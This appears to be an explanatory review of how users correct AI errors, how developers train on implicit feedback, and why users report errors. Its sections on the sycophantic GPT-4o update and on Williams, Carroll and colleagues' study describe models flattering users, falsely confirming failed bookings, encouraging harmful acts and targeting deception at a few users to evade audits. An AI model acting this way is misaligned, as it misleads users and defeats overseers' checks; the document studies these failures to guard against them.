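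The average error in a meal's energy content was 72 kilocalories with the AI method and 103 with manual editing, but errors in protein, carbohydrate and fat did not differ significantly. The two apps also used different food databases, which could explain the difference in energy error. Yet participants' median confidence in the corrected record rose from 3 to 4 out of 5, as did their trust, and 27 of the 30 preferred the AI method. People who feel more confident have less reason to check, so if an easier method raises confidence, its accuracy must rise in proportion to keep oversight as strong.

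If the traveller only wants to change a dinner booking from 7 to 8 o'clock, editing the time directly is still quicker than asking the AI, and it leaves nothing else to check. Liu and colleagues suggest that apps should let people switch between the two methods, asking the AI for changes that affect several fields and editing isolated values themselves.

### When the fastest method leaves the most errors

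Li, Guilmet and colleagues (2025), in *Say it or AI it*, studied text correction in virtual reality, where people often have no keyboard. Sixteen participants corrected sentences in which speech recognition had got words wrong. They selected the faulty passage by looking at it, then either spoke it again, had a language model rewrite it from context, or used a version that let them switch between the two methods.

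For sentences with one wrong word, AI rewriting took an average of 17.9 seconds, compared with 24.3 seconds when people could switch and 34.9 seconds when they could only speak. The researchers considered the accuracy of AI rewriting acceptable. The same people then corrected sentences with two to four errors each.

| Method | Seconds per sentence | Word error rate | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
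| AI rewriting only | 25.7 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Speaking only | 33.8 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Switching between them | 39.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The word error rate is roughly the share of words that differ from the intended sentence, and the last column measures how much the meaning had changed, where 0 is no change. A rate of 0.41 is very high. A ten-word sentence with two to four wrong words would have a rate of 0.2 to 0.4 before any correction, so the AI may have failed to improve many of the sentences.

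Participants still liked using the AI. When they could switch methods, they used only the AI for 62% of the harder sentences and only speech for 4%. Workload ratings barely differed among the three methods, but participants gave the switching method the highest usability score, so they seem to have valued having an alternative.

Errors were probably more common with AI rewriting alone because people could only ask the AI to guess again, not because its fluent text fooled them. When people could switch between AI rewriting and speaking, they used the AI for 62% of sentences, and the average error rate was 0.12. If the AI's error rate on those sentences had been 0.41, as it was with AI rewriting alone, the average would have been at least 0.25. People presumably kept the AI's version when it was right and spoke when it was wrong, so they could often recognise its errors.

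The AI method was fast because participants didn't have to say anything, but it was inaccurate because the model didn't receive the intended words. A "try again" button in a chatbot has the same weakness.

Switching was worth the extra time. It took about 14 seconds longer than AI rewriting but would leave about three fewer wrong words in a ten-word sentence, which is under 5 seconds for each error avoided. A company that tested only speed and workload would have chosen the AI-only method. To find the extra errors, it would have had to compare the finished sentences with what people had meant to write.

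The model was Gemma 3 27B, which ran on a local computer and received only the faulty sentence and a short instruction. A stronger model that also had the preceding conversation would guess better, but it still could not recover a name or number that appeared nowhere else.

In the harder task, people who switched methods did so after about two failures, whichever one they had started with. Some people interviewed by Sharma and colleagues described a similar limit with chatbots. An assistant might therefore offer a different way of correcting after the first failed attempt, before the user gives up.

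### One-click controls for long conversations

Some corrections concern the whole conversation, such as when the assistant has drifted from the original request or buried the one useful line in a long answer. For *RecalibrateGPT*, Wani (2026) asked 12 people who used language models almost daily what frustrated them, and collected 96 examples of corrections they had typed repeatedly. He sorted these into four kinds of fatigue: retyping the same constraints, scanning long answers, being unable to decide what to do next, and struggling with a conversation that had lost its context.

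RecalibrateGPT adds five buttons that work on the conversation so far.

| Button | What it does | Fatigue it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Steers the answer back towards the original goal | Lost context |
| Replay | Lists the established facts, open questions and next step | Scanning |
| Delta | Shows what changed since the previous answer | Retyping |
| Scope | Narrows the answer to a subtopic the user picks | Retyping |
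| Steer | Suggests three follow-up questions about what is still missing | Indecision |

Anchor converts the original goal and the latest answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is close to 1 when the meanings are similar, and redirects answers that score low. This could catch an answer that has drifted from planning a trip to Lisbon to the history of Portuguese tiles. It probably wouldn't catch a flight on the wrong day, because a plan for 15 May would produce almost the same numbers as a plan for 14 May. If the user has changed her goal since her first message, Anchor could also steer answers back to the old one.

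Delta may be the most useful of the five for oversight, because a list of differences would save the traveller from comparing the old and new plans line by line. Delta also compares meanings, so it might miss a changed digit. An exact text comparison would be safer for dates and prices.

The evidence that the buttons reduce fatigue is weak. It comes from the same 12 people whose complaints had shaped the design. They looked at pairs of screens from a simulated conversation about a new diabetes diagnosis, one with the buttons and one without. All 12 found the version with the buttons less tiring. They rated the workload at 2.7 out of 7 with the buttons and 5.4 without, and gave the system 86.5 out of 100 for usability.

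Wani describes this as halving the workload, but the scale starts at 1, so a score of 2.7 does not mean half as much work as 5.4. More importantly, participants compared example screens, and the study did not measure how long a correction took or whether the answers became more accurate. Participants could also easily tell which version was new. The pilot shows that regular users find the idea appealing, and Wani presents the results as evidence of feasibility, not of a general effect.

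### Do the companies' guidelines hold up?

Microsoft, Google and Apple all published guidelines for designing AI products in 2019, before chatbots based on large language models became common. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how each company produced them. Microsoft reduced 168 candidate guidelines to 18 and tested their clarity and relevance with designers. Google drew on its product teams and academic research for its 113 guidelines, and Apple presented its 59 without references or data.

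Wright and colleagues found extensive advice on handling errors in all three sets of company guidelines. Google's has one chapter on user feedback and control and another on failing gracefully. They compared what the companies emphasise but did not assess whether the advice works. The experiments above provide a partial test of four recommendations.

Interfaces should make correction efficient. Microsoft lists several ways to get this wrong, such as leaving users unsure whether they can correct the system, or making correction take too much effort. The interviews with inexperienced users support the first point, since most of them hadn't known that they could give feedback, and the meal study supports the second. The virtual reality experiment shows that efficiency also has to include the errors left at the end, which matters for oversight. If a method saves 14 seconds but leaves three more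 wrong words, the user still has to fix them later, or the next reader has to deal with them.

Apple recommends using guided corrections, which offer specific alternatives, wherever possible because they take less effort than free-form ones. The evidence for this is mixed. People liked the suggestions in the meal app, and in the video experiment the structured methods kept their quality better over a long session. But free text gave the most information for the first 75 clips and produced the most accurate models.

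Guided correction also requires the designer to anticipate the error. Zhao and Xu (2025) write in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* that AI errors are less predictable than those in ordinary software, where a web form can detect a badly typed email address and display a specific message. A list of suggestions suits a meal record, which tends to go wrong in a few familiar ways, but no list would cover all the ways a travel plan can go wrong. Apple's advice therefore seems sound for narrow, repetitive tasks but doubtful as a general rule for chatbots.

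A third recommendation is that corrections should take effect quickly, and Microsoft lists delay among the common pitfalls. The advice is plausible, but none of these experiments varied the delay. Users also need to see what the correction changed. If a new plan appeared instantly but didn't show what had changed, the traveller would have to check everything again.

Microsoft and Apple both warn against making people correct the same system over and over. Microsoft says repeated correction can take users more effort than doing the task themselves, and suggests letting them turn the feature off. Apple warns that people will abandon a feature if the task seems easier without it, and tells designers never to rely on corrections to make up for poor results. It also presents corrections as one of several ways to deal with mistakes that designers have first tried to avoid.

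This last recommendation probably matters more than the choice of input method. Suppose someone drinks almond milk every morning and the meal app always records it as dairy. Based on the averages from the meal study, fixing this by hand would take about 6.5 hours over a year, and telling the AI each time would take about 5. If the app remembered the first correction, the year's total would be less than a minute. None of these user studies tested this kind of memory. Remembering corrections would also create a new risk, because if the person ordered dairy milk at a café, the app might record almond milk without asking.

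## Can a system learn from what users do instead of asking them?

Developers can train a model on users' ordinary reactions, and models trained this way have done better on several tests. Users' reactions probably account for only part of the gain, because these models also learned from stronger models' answers. A model rewarded for avoiding complaints may also learn to please or mislead users instead of making fewer mistakes.

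Few users click a rating button, but many edit, retry, reword or complain because they want a better answer for themselves. If developers can learn from these reactions, that effort also helps other people, and nobody has to fill in a form.

### From a conversation to a training example

Suppose the traveller writes, "Plan three days in Lisbon. My conference opens on 14 May." The assistant's plan has her landing on 15 May, and she replies, "No, I need to land on the 13th." A developer can turn this exchange into a training example in four steps.

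1. A language model reads the log and detects that her reply is a reaction to the plan, not a new request.
2. It classifies the reply as a correction that says both what is wrong and how to fix it.
3. The developer pairs the rejected plan with a better one that lands on the 13th. The better plan may be the assistant's own revision or a new answer from another model.
4. The developer trains the model on this pair and thousands of others, so that it becomes more likely to give the better answer to the original request.

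A common method for the last step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model with a copy from before training. Let *G* be how many times more likely the model has become to write the better answer, and *B* the same for the rejected answer. Leaving out a constant that controls how far the model moves from the copy, training tries to increase

*G* / (*G* + *B*).

Before training, *G* and *B* are both 1, so the result is 0.5. If the model becomes twice as likely to write the better plan and half as likely to write the rejected one, the result rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8.

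What the model learns depends on the original request. This traveller's request included the date her conference opened, so the model learns from the pair to check arrival dates. If she had mentioned the conference only when she complained, training on the pair would reward the model for guessing a date that nothing in the request implied. The vegan pasta correction described earlier would cause the same problem.

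### An early demonstration

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for user reactions in a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. One author read 300 conversations and kept 223 after removing those that were offensive or not in English. About a third of these contained feedback, and there were 101 cases of it in total.

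| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Gives positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

They then asked a language model, Mixtral, to find the same cases. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 (43%) matched the researcher's labels, and it found 58% of the cases the researcher had labeled. It put only 38 cases in the right category. Asking the model to rate its confidence didn't help, because it gave the top score to over 96% of the cases.

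The method extracted 173,859 examples from the whole collection. If its accuracy stayed the same, only about 75,000 of these would match a person's labels, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered many of the mismatches debatable.

The researchers trained three small models on 8,448 answers that had apparently drawn positive feedback. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the untrained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the untrained versions had never learned to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data might have helped. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest model beat its untrained version in 78% of comparisons after training on the praised answers, and in 75% after training on the same number of randomly chosen chats. With two other automated judges, the gap was 4 and 6 points. Choosing praised answers therefore seems to have helped, but much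 less than the comparisons with untrained versions suggest.

### Where does the better answer come from?

Users who complain about a bad answer often don't supply a good one. When Shi and colleagues built WildFeedback from ChatGPT conversations, they used GPT-4 to write the missing answers. GPT-4 summarised what each dissatisfied user seemed to want, then wrote a new answer with that summary and a reminder to be safe as instructions. This produced 20,281 pairs of original and new answers.

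The user never saw the new answer, so a model is guessing that the user would prefer it. In a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4 judged that over 70% of its own new answers matched the users' preferences better than the rejected ones. The figure was about 50% for smaller models that wrote their own training answers, and Shi and colleagues discarded the pairs that failed this check.

Training on WildFeedback raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 15.4% to 32.4% on a test of 500 technical questions. Training it instead on GPT-4's answers to prompts from ordinary instruction datasets raised the score to 30.5%, so most of the improvement didn't require users' complaints.

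The evidence for training on complaints is stronger when the small models wrote their own training answers. In that setup, WildFeedback beat the instruction prompts in 11 of 12 comparisons across three models and four measures, by up to 7 points. But the prompts differed as well as the feedback, so the gains may have come from using real conversations instead of artificial instructions. The study did not test this by training a version on WildChat conversations without complaints.

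*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also uses follow-up messages to rewrite earlier answers, but adds a persona that a model infers for each user. This could help with the vegan recipe, because the system could apply the preference only to the person who expressed it. Its best version won a modest 54.9% of comparisons overall, with 60.3% on first answers and 52.6% on later ones.

Apart from the error, the two answers in a pair should also be as similar as possible. If the better Lisbon plan also has a friendlier tone and a different hotel, training rewards those changes too. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the passages they liked and disliked and explain why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite gave a new pair. Training on these pairs worked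 better than training on whole answers that people had ranked. The annotators did more work than most users would, but comments attached to a passage, like those in FeedbackGPT, could provide similar data.

### Learning from edits

When users edit the output, they supply a better answer. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a single edit can provide three kinds of training signal. If the traveller changes "15 May" to "13 May", the developer can treat the edited plan as better than the original, use it as an example of what to write, or measure the size of the edit and train the system to need smaller ones.

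Each use can go wrong. Changing one digit is a tiny edit, but the error would have made her miss the opening of her conference. If she fixes the flight and overlooks the hotel booking, the edited plan still contains an error that the model may learn to copy. Misra and colleagues prove that the best kind of signal depends on the user, the data and the type of model. In the two settings they tested, combining several kinds of signal worked better than relying on any one.

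A developer can also use edits without retraining the model. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) presents CIPHER, a method that infers the preference behind a user's edits and applies it to later responses. CIPHER did better than the alternatives on two tasks, but the user was simulated with GPT-4. A simulated user probably edits more consistently than a real one, who may notice a problem and not fix it.

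People also edit text that isn't wrong. The clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues often added details for an insurer or shortened a note to suit their own style. A model trained on all these edits together might give a paediatrician's notes the kind of details a surgeon adds for insurers.

### Is the signal too noisy?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested whether the content of complaints improves training. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests for each version of the training data, then trained two weaker models on them. The table gives the results for WildChat. Higher scores are better, and the two tests use different scales.

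| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave both models their best scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations. But on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it did worse than using random requests and ignoring complaints. The researchers suggest that learning to infer unstated wishes may make a model less careful about following clear instructions. This would fit the Lisbon example, where a complaint that adds new information teaches the model to guess.

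Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that automated judges underrate how much feedback helps. For planted errors that their larger model fixed only when given feedback, a strong judge preferred the corrected answer in only 54.6% of cases. The figure for real conversations was 34%, but it is less reliable because their method of deciding which answers had fixed the problem agreed poorly with people on those conversations.

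The judge seems to have trouble recognising corrections that a model couldn't have made unaided. When the larger model acted as the judge, it chose the right answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without feedback and 72.2% for errors it needed help to fix. An automated judge may therefore be most likely to miss the value of the complaints that contain the most new information. Shi and colleagues found that giving the judge a summary of the user's preferences made its choices match those preferences more closely.

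The reply is a good reason to distrust comparisons in which the judge hasn't seen the complaint. It explains the WildBench results less convincingly, because those came from new questions that had no user complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only revisions and didn't train a model, so they haven't shown that training on the complaints would improve one.

### What do a retry and a silence mean?

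A retry may mean that the answer was wrong, that the user has changed her mind, or that she wants to see other suggestions. In the 2024 study, one user asked a model how it worked and then wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the researcher considered it a new question. Treating the message as a complaint would penalise an answer that may have been fine.

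Praise can be misleading too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that some users praised a model for going along with an inappropriate request, or to encourage it to carry out a harmful task. A developer who rewarded the model whenever users praised it would reinforce some of those answers.

Silence is even harder to interpret. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out cases where a user ignores an error and carries on, because nobody can identify them without already knowing about the error. Suppose 100 users each get one answer, and 40 of the answers are wrong. If 90% of users say nothing after a right answer and 50% say nothing after a wrong one, 74 users stay silent, and 20 of them (27%) received a wrong answer. If frustrated users give up more easily, so that 80% say nothing after a wrong answer, the share rises to 37%. A system that treated silence as approval would then record fewer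 complaints about the same answers.

Developers could reduce this ambiguity by asking a small random sample of users, including those who said nothing, what they thought. Most people would still have nothing to fill in, and developers could use the sample to estimate how often users who said nothing had received a wrong answer.

### Thumbs ratings and the sycophantic GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and released the update.

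OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because users can favour agreeable answers.

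A small increase in the weight of users' ratings can be enough to make a system reward a flattering answer over an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer 0.70 and the flattering one 0.60, while users' ratings score them 0.60 and 0.75. If ratings make up 35% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.665 to 0.6525. If they make up 45%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.6675 to 0.655. The ranking changes at 40%, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

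Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured success partly through thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped train the model. If users like being flattered, they will rate flattering responses highly in both training and testing.

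This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't include an experiment that removes only the ratings. The ratings plausibly contributed, but the assessment doesn't establish how much. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users later regret following bad advice, but not when they never learn that it was bad.

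### When a model learns to mislead users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how severe this problem could become by repeatedly training a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training and rarely behaved badly before this training.

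| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Encourage it |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

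The booking case is the closest to everyday use. The simulated users couldn't see the error message and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted an error, so it got better ratings by lying. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport, long after giving her rating.

The model could also learn to mislead only the people who would reward it. In the therapy chats, Williams and colleagues had as few as 2% of the simulated users give good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with these users.

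These results show that the behaviour can emerge, but they don't measure how often it would with real users. The researchers chose situations where they expected problems and instructed a language model to give feedback that would cause them. They found similar effects in models of up to 27 billion parameters, all much weaker than today's leading systems. Real users also vary more, and some would check their booking before rating the assistant.

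### Can developers keep the benefits without the deception?

One remedy is to combine users' ratings with other signals, but those signals have to target the actual problem. Williams and colleagues added general safety data, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The models still scored better on standard safety tests, which made them look safer than they were.

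*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers trained a model called the alignment teacher partly on tasks with simulated users, who sometimes left out information. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations, so the developers added two automated graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding an answer. They set the penalties according to how often each grader's warnings matched human labels, then multiplied the original reward by them. Multiplying makes it harder for a high helpfulness reward to make up for a fault. For example, an answer with a reward of 0.9 and a penalty factor of 0.3 ends up with 0.27.

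The penalties reduced the number of questions, but that isn't always an improvement. An assistant that books a flight without asking when the conference opens may book the wrong one.

Developers can also check accuracy independently of what users think. In the booking case, a program could compare the assistant's claim with the booking tool's record and reject any false confirmation. Williams and colleagues tried a broader version, using another model to remove conversations with harmful behaviour from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking case the model stopped lying and instead learned to discourage people from booking. A check for false claims would miss that, so the developer would also need to track how many requested bookings the assistant completes.

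A developer could catch problems that the training signals miss by keeping some conversations out of training and having auditors check the answers against the facts. Counting thumbs up or down, or complaints, in these conversations wouldn't be enough, because these users could be just as easy to please or mislead. If complaints fell from 10 to 5 per 100 conversations while auditors still found 20 wrong answers, the system would have become better at avoiding complaints without becoming more accurate. The auditors would also need to sample particular groups of users more heavily, since a random sample can easily miss behaviour aimed at 2% of users.

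### Consent and privacy

A user who rewords a request may not realise that she is producing training data, whereas one who clicks thumbs-down at least knows that she is judging the answer. WildChat offered people free access to a chatbot in return for their conversation logs, which made the exchange fairly clear. Looking for feedback can also lead developers to private material, since one of the nine signs of satisfaction that Shi and colleagues looked for was a user sharing personal details. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* names privacy leakage as a concern and asks others to use its method only for research. A developer could tell users plainly how it uses their reactions, let them opt out, and remove identifying details before training. But removing details may also remove what made a correction meaningful, such as the date of a conference. And if people with sensitive medical or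 legal questions opt out most often, the model will learn least from the conversations where its errors may do the most harm.

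## Why would users report an error when others get the benefit?

People who flag posts on social media often say they do it to protect others, and some stop when they never learn what happened to their reports. Reporting an AI error probably depends on similar goodwill, because reporting takes the user's time now, while any improvement comes later and mostly helps other people.

### Why ten seconds can be too long

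Suppose the traveller has corrected her plan by moving her flight to 13 May. She could then press a button to report the original error to the assistant's developer, which would take her ten seconds. But she will probably be back from Lisbon before the developer fixes the problem, so the report is unlikely to help her on this trip.

For users as a whole, the report would be a bargain. Say that 10,000 of them would each lose two minutes to the same error, and that her report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing about a fix. On average it saves them 20 minutes, which is 120 times what it costs her. But if she considers only her own time, the report is worth making only when

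*p* × *s* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that her report brings about a fix, *s* is the time the fix would save her, and *c* is the time the report takes. With these numbers, she would have to expect to lose almost three hours to the same error in future. If she expects to lose nothing, the left side is zero and no report is quick enough. Cutting it from ten seconds to two helps only if she has some other reason to report.

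Economists call this a free-rider problem. Everyone gets the fix whether or not they reported the error, so each user can leave reporting to someone else. Free riding does little harm when an error is common. For illustration, the table uses an assumed 2% chance that each person who encounters an error will report it, whatever the others do.

| People who meet the error | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports it |
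|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 50 | 1 | 36% |
| 500 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

The traveller can't tell how many other people have seen the same error. She may assume that someone has already reported it, but if 50 people have seen it, there is a 37% chance that none of the other 49 reported it.

### Why people flag posts, and why they stop

Social media companies have relied on volunteers' reports for much longer than AI companies have. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) argues that flags help these companies by spreading the work of finding offensive posts among users, and by letting a company defend its decisions by pointing to what its community wants. A flag button could serve the second purpose even if the company acted on very few flags, so having one is weak evidence that anyone reads the reports.

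Flags also give little information about what is wrong. On Vine, a short-video service, a flag recorded only that somebody objected. YouTube had menus of reasons, a field for the time the offending material appeared, and 500 characters for details. But Crawford and Gillespie found no way for a user to say that something was troubling but worth keeping. A flag also doesn't show whether the objection is sound. Several Facebook users flagged a picture of two men kissing, from a British soap opera, as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologised after a public row.

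For *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), Zhang, Montague and Jhaver interviewed 25 people, most of them from marginalised groups, who had recently flagged posts. More than half thought every user had a responsibility to flag posts that break a community's norms. One compared flagging to picking up plastic bottles in the street. Another said the stranger he helped might one day turn out to be a friend or a brother. People also flagged posts because friends asked them to, and one admitted he might do so without looking at them.

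Users who felt this duty were often discouraged. Several people said that a platform had ignored their flags or promised action and then done nothing. Some kept going back to see whether the post was still there, which added to their work. Some concluded that the system was a smokescreen and stopped flagging.

Others became selective. One interviewee now picks which posts to flag because so many flags get ignored. Another decided not to report a post that accused a sexual assault victim of lying, because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. If many people behave like this, users will mostly report the kinds of problems a company already acts on.

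A minority had faced retaliation. One woman received abusive private messages after she publicly criticized a post and flagged it. The flag was anonymous, so her public comment probably identified her. A few people also worried about what the platform's staff could see. Weariness especially affected people whose identity attracts abuse, since they come across more posts that need flagging.

These interviews can't show how common any of the motives are. The study included only people who flag posts, so it left out people whose sense of duty isn't enough to make them flag.

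### How AI errors differ from offensive posts

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their findings could inform a flag for harmful chatbot output, and some of those findings should carry over. People who report AI errors also give up time, often have to fit the problem into someone else's categories, and may never hear back. But reporting AI errors differs from what they studied in at least four ways, most of which make people less likely to report.

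An offensive post stays visible to other people, so someone who flags it can picture who they are protecting. A chatbot's answer usually appears to only one person, and the next user may get a different one. To report a wrong date, a traveller would have to care about strangers who might some day get a similar error.

The traveller can also correct her plan herself in the chat, and after that she no longer needs the developer's help. By contrast, people have a reason to flag a post because only the platform can remove it for everyone.

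It is harder to tell whether reporting an AI error worked than to check whether a flagged post was removed. If an assistant gets the date wrong in one plan out of ten, a user who tries again has a 90% chance of seeing the right date even if the developer has changed nothing.

Users may also hesitate to report a chatbot's error for fear of exposing private information, since a useful report may need to include the conversation and anything they said in it about their health or employer. When reporting a person, they may instead fear abuse from that person's followers.

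### Users who go looking for harm

Some users do much more than click a button. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how ordinary people detect and investigate harmful behaviour in the systems they use. Its case studies suggest that these users succeed partly because of what they know from their own lives and from using the systems in real settings.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website to help people find and report harmful images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Users can compare the images from two prompts side by side, look back at earlier prompts and browse examples of known harms. On the report form, they describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. The form includes this last item mainly because a suggested fix helps show what the user objected to.

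Forty-five students at an American university used the site for 40 minutes and wrote 164 reports. About three-quarters of the reports compared the results of different prompts. One student, who was from Pakistan, saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until he compared them with those for "Indian people" and noticed that the Pakistani images were of much worse quality.

Students took more than 12 minutes on average to submit a first report, and they explored about five sets of prompts per report. If they used the full 40 minutes and wrote all the reports in that time, each report took about 11 minutes, or 66 times as long as the ten-second report above.

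After the session, the students could keep using the site's forum for three weeks. Seventeen of the 45 posted a total of 62 comments. That may be a respectable share for an unpaid activity, but the students had just spent a session learning about AI harms, so their participation is weak evidence of how many ordinary users would take part. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had written only one or two reports. Deng and colleagues suggest letting people choose small tasks, such as commenting on a report or checking one, which seems sensible because few users will have 40 minutes to spare.

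Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living reviewed the reports and found them useful. However, the system was not their own, and they were only imagining how they would use the reports. The study shows that students can write reports that professionals value, but not that the reports improved any product.

Companies have also invited the public to look for faults. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) lists examples including Twitter's 2021 bounty for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm, an OpenAI feedback contest, and an event at the hacking conference DEF CON where more than 2,000 people tested chatbots. A bounty or contest gives people something to gain from reporting, which partly solves the incentive problem. But it attracts people who set out to find faults, so it is a poor substitute for reports from people who come across them in ordinary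 use, such as the traveller whose flight lands on the wrong day.

Another way to encourage reports is to have an AI write them. Park and colleagues gave 71 people tools for testing a shopping assistant, including one that pointed out possible failures and another that drafted the report. People often accepted the drafts with little change. This saves effort, but if the draft describes the problem wrongly, the developer receives an AI's mistake that a person has approved. A safer version might ask users to write a sentence themselves before seeing a draft.

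### What might keep people reporting

According to REPHRAIN, a British research centre, 69% of people in a nationally representative survey thought platforms should make it easier to report harmful content. Easier reporting would help people who already want to report something but find it a nuisance. The rest would still have nothing to gain from reporting, even if the form were shorter.

The main experimental evidence on report design comes from Shim and Jhaver's *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024). They asked 2,936 people in the United States to flag an inappropriate post using one of 54 simulated designs. The designs differed in the list of reasons, the guidelines on display, the information about who would review the flag, and whether there was a comment box. Showing the guidelines made the process seem more transparent, and the comment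 box made people feel they had more say.

These results describe how a process feels to people who have been told to use it. They don't show that either feature leads more people to report real problems, and a comment box takes time to fill in. Making the box optional, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, seems a reasonable compromise.

Sending users a receipt for their report probably isn't enough on its own. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had received one but were frustrated that the post was still up weeks later. Participants in both studies wanted to know the outcome. Zhang and colleagues recommend a display that shows which stage a report has reached, like a parcel tracking page. Facebook already had something similar when Crawford and Gillespie tried it, and the company answered their test complaints within 24 hours with a short explanation. Neither study tested whether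 such a display keeps people reporting.

Telling people why their reports were rejected may also be worthwhile. Shim and Jhaver cite research in which people viewed a process more favorably when it was open about how a decision was made, even when the decision went against them. An explanation could also show a user that the AI had been right.

AI developers would find it harder to tell users what happened after a report, because they can't simply take an error down. A developer might honestly tell the traveller that it has added her case to its tests, and that the new model gets the date right in 19 of 20 attempts. "We've fixed this" would be more satisfying, but it could lead her to stop checking dates.

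Zhang and colleagues suggest showing users a notice such as "15 other users reported this post". Some of their interviewees thought that more flags made removal more likely, so the notice might encourage people to add their own. It might also discourage them, since a user who learns that 15 people have already reported an error has less reason to report it. For an AI error, it might be better to use the notice to ask for something the earlier reports lacked, such as the wording of the user's request.

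The students who used WeAudit could see which topics others had covered, and 12 of the 45 said this nudged them towards neglected ones. Even so, race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear whether the display made the reports more varied.

Duplicate reports of an AI error are harder to recognise than duplicate flags on a post. Two travellers given wrong flight dates will describe different cities and days, so someone has to recognise that the underlying error is the same. Park and colleagues built an AI tool that combines reports into a dashboard for the developer's staff. The four practitioners they interviewed wanted more than a summary, including information on how each finding had come about. Grouping duplicate reports could also help the people who submit them, because a developer that fixes an error could notify everyone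 who reported it.

A large group of similar reports shouldn't automatically come first, though. A rare error can do more harm than a common one, and a large group of reports may come from people acting together. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed had friends and colleagues whose accounts were suspended after hostile users flagged them en masse. An AI developer that trained on the most common complaints could face a similar campaign against answers that are true but unpopular.

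If other users have to confirm a report, they may reject it because they don't recognize the harm. Deng and colleagues recruited 84 people online to check the students' reports, and on average 80% of them could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. But a few reports would have failed a majority vote because most of the checkers couldn't see the harm, though everyone on the research team could. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people in groups with few members among the checkers.

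Under all of these measures, the traveller still does the work and others benefit. A report could help her too if it came with something she wanted. Facebook offers people who flag a post the chance to block or mute its author, so they get some relief at once, whatever the moderators decide. A chatbot could respond to a report by checking the rest of her plan for the same kind of error. Or, after she has corrected the date, it could ask whether it may send that correction to the developer, and she would only have to say yes. This approach looks more promising than another thank-you message, though it still can't bring in reports of errors that users didn't notice.

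### Is it fair to rely on volunteers?

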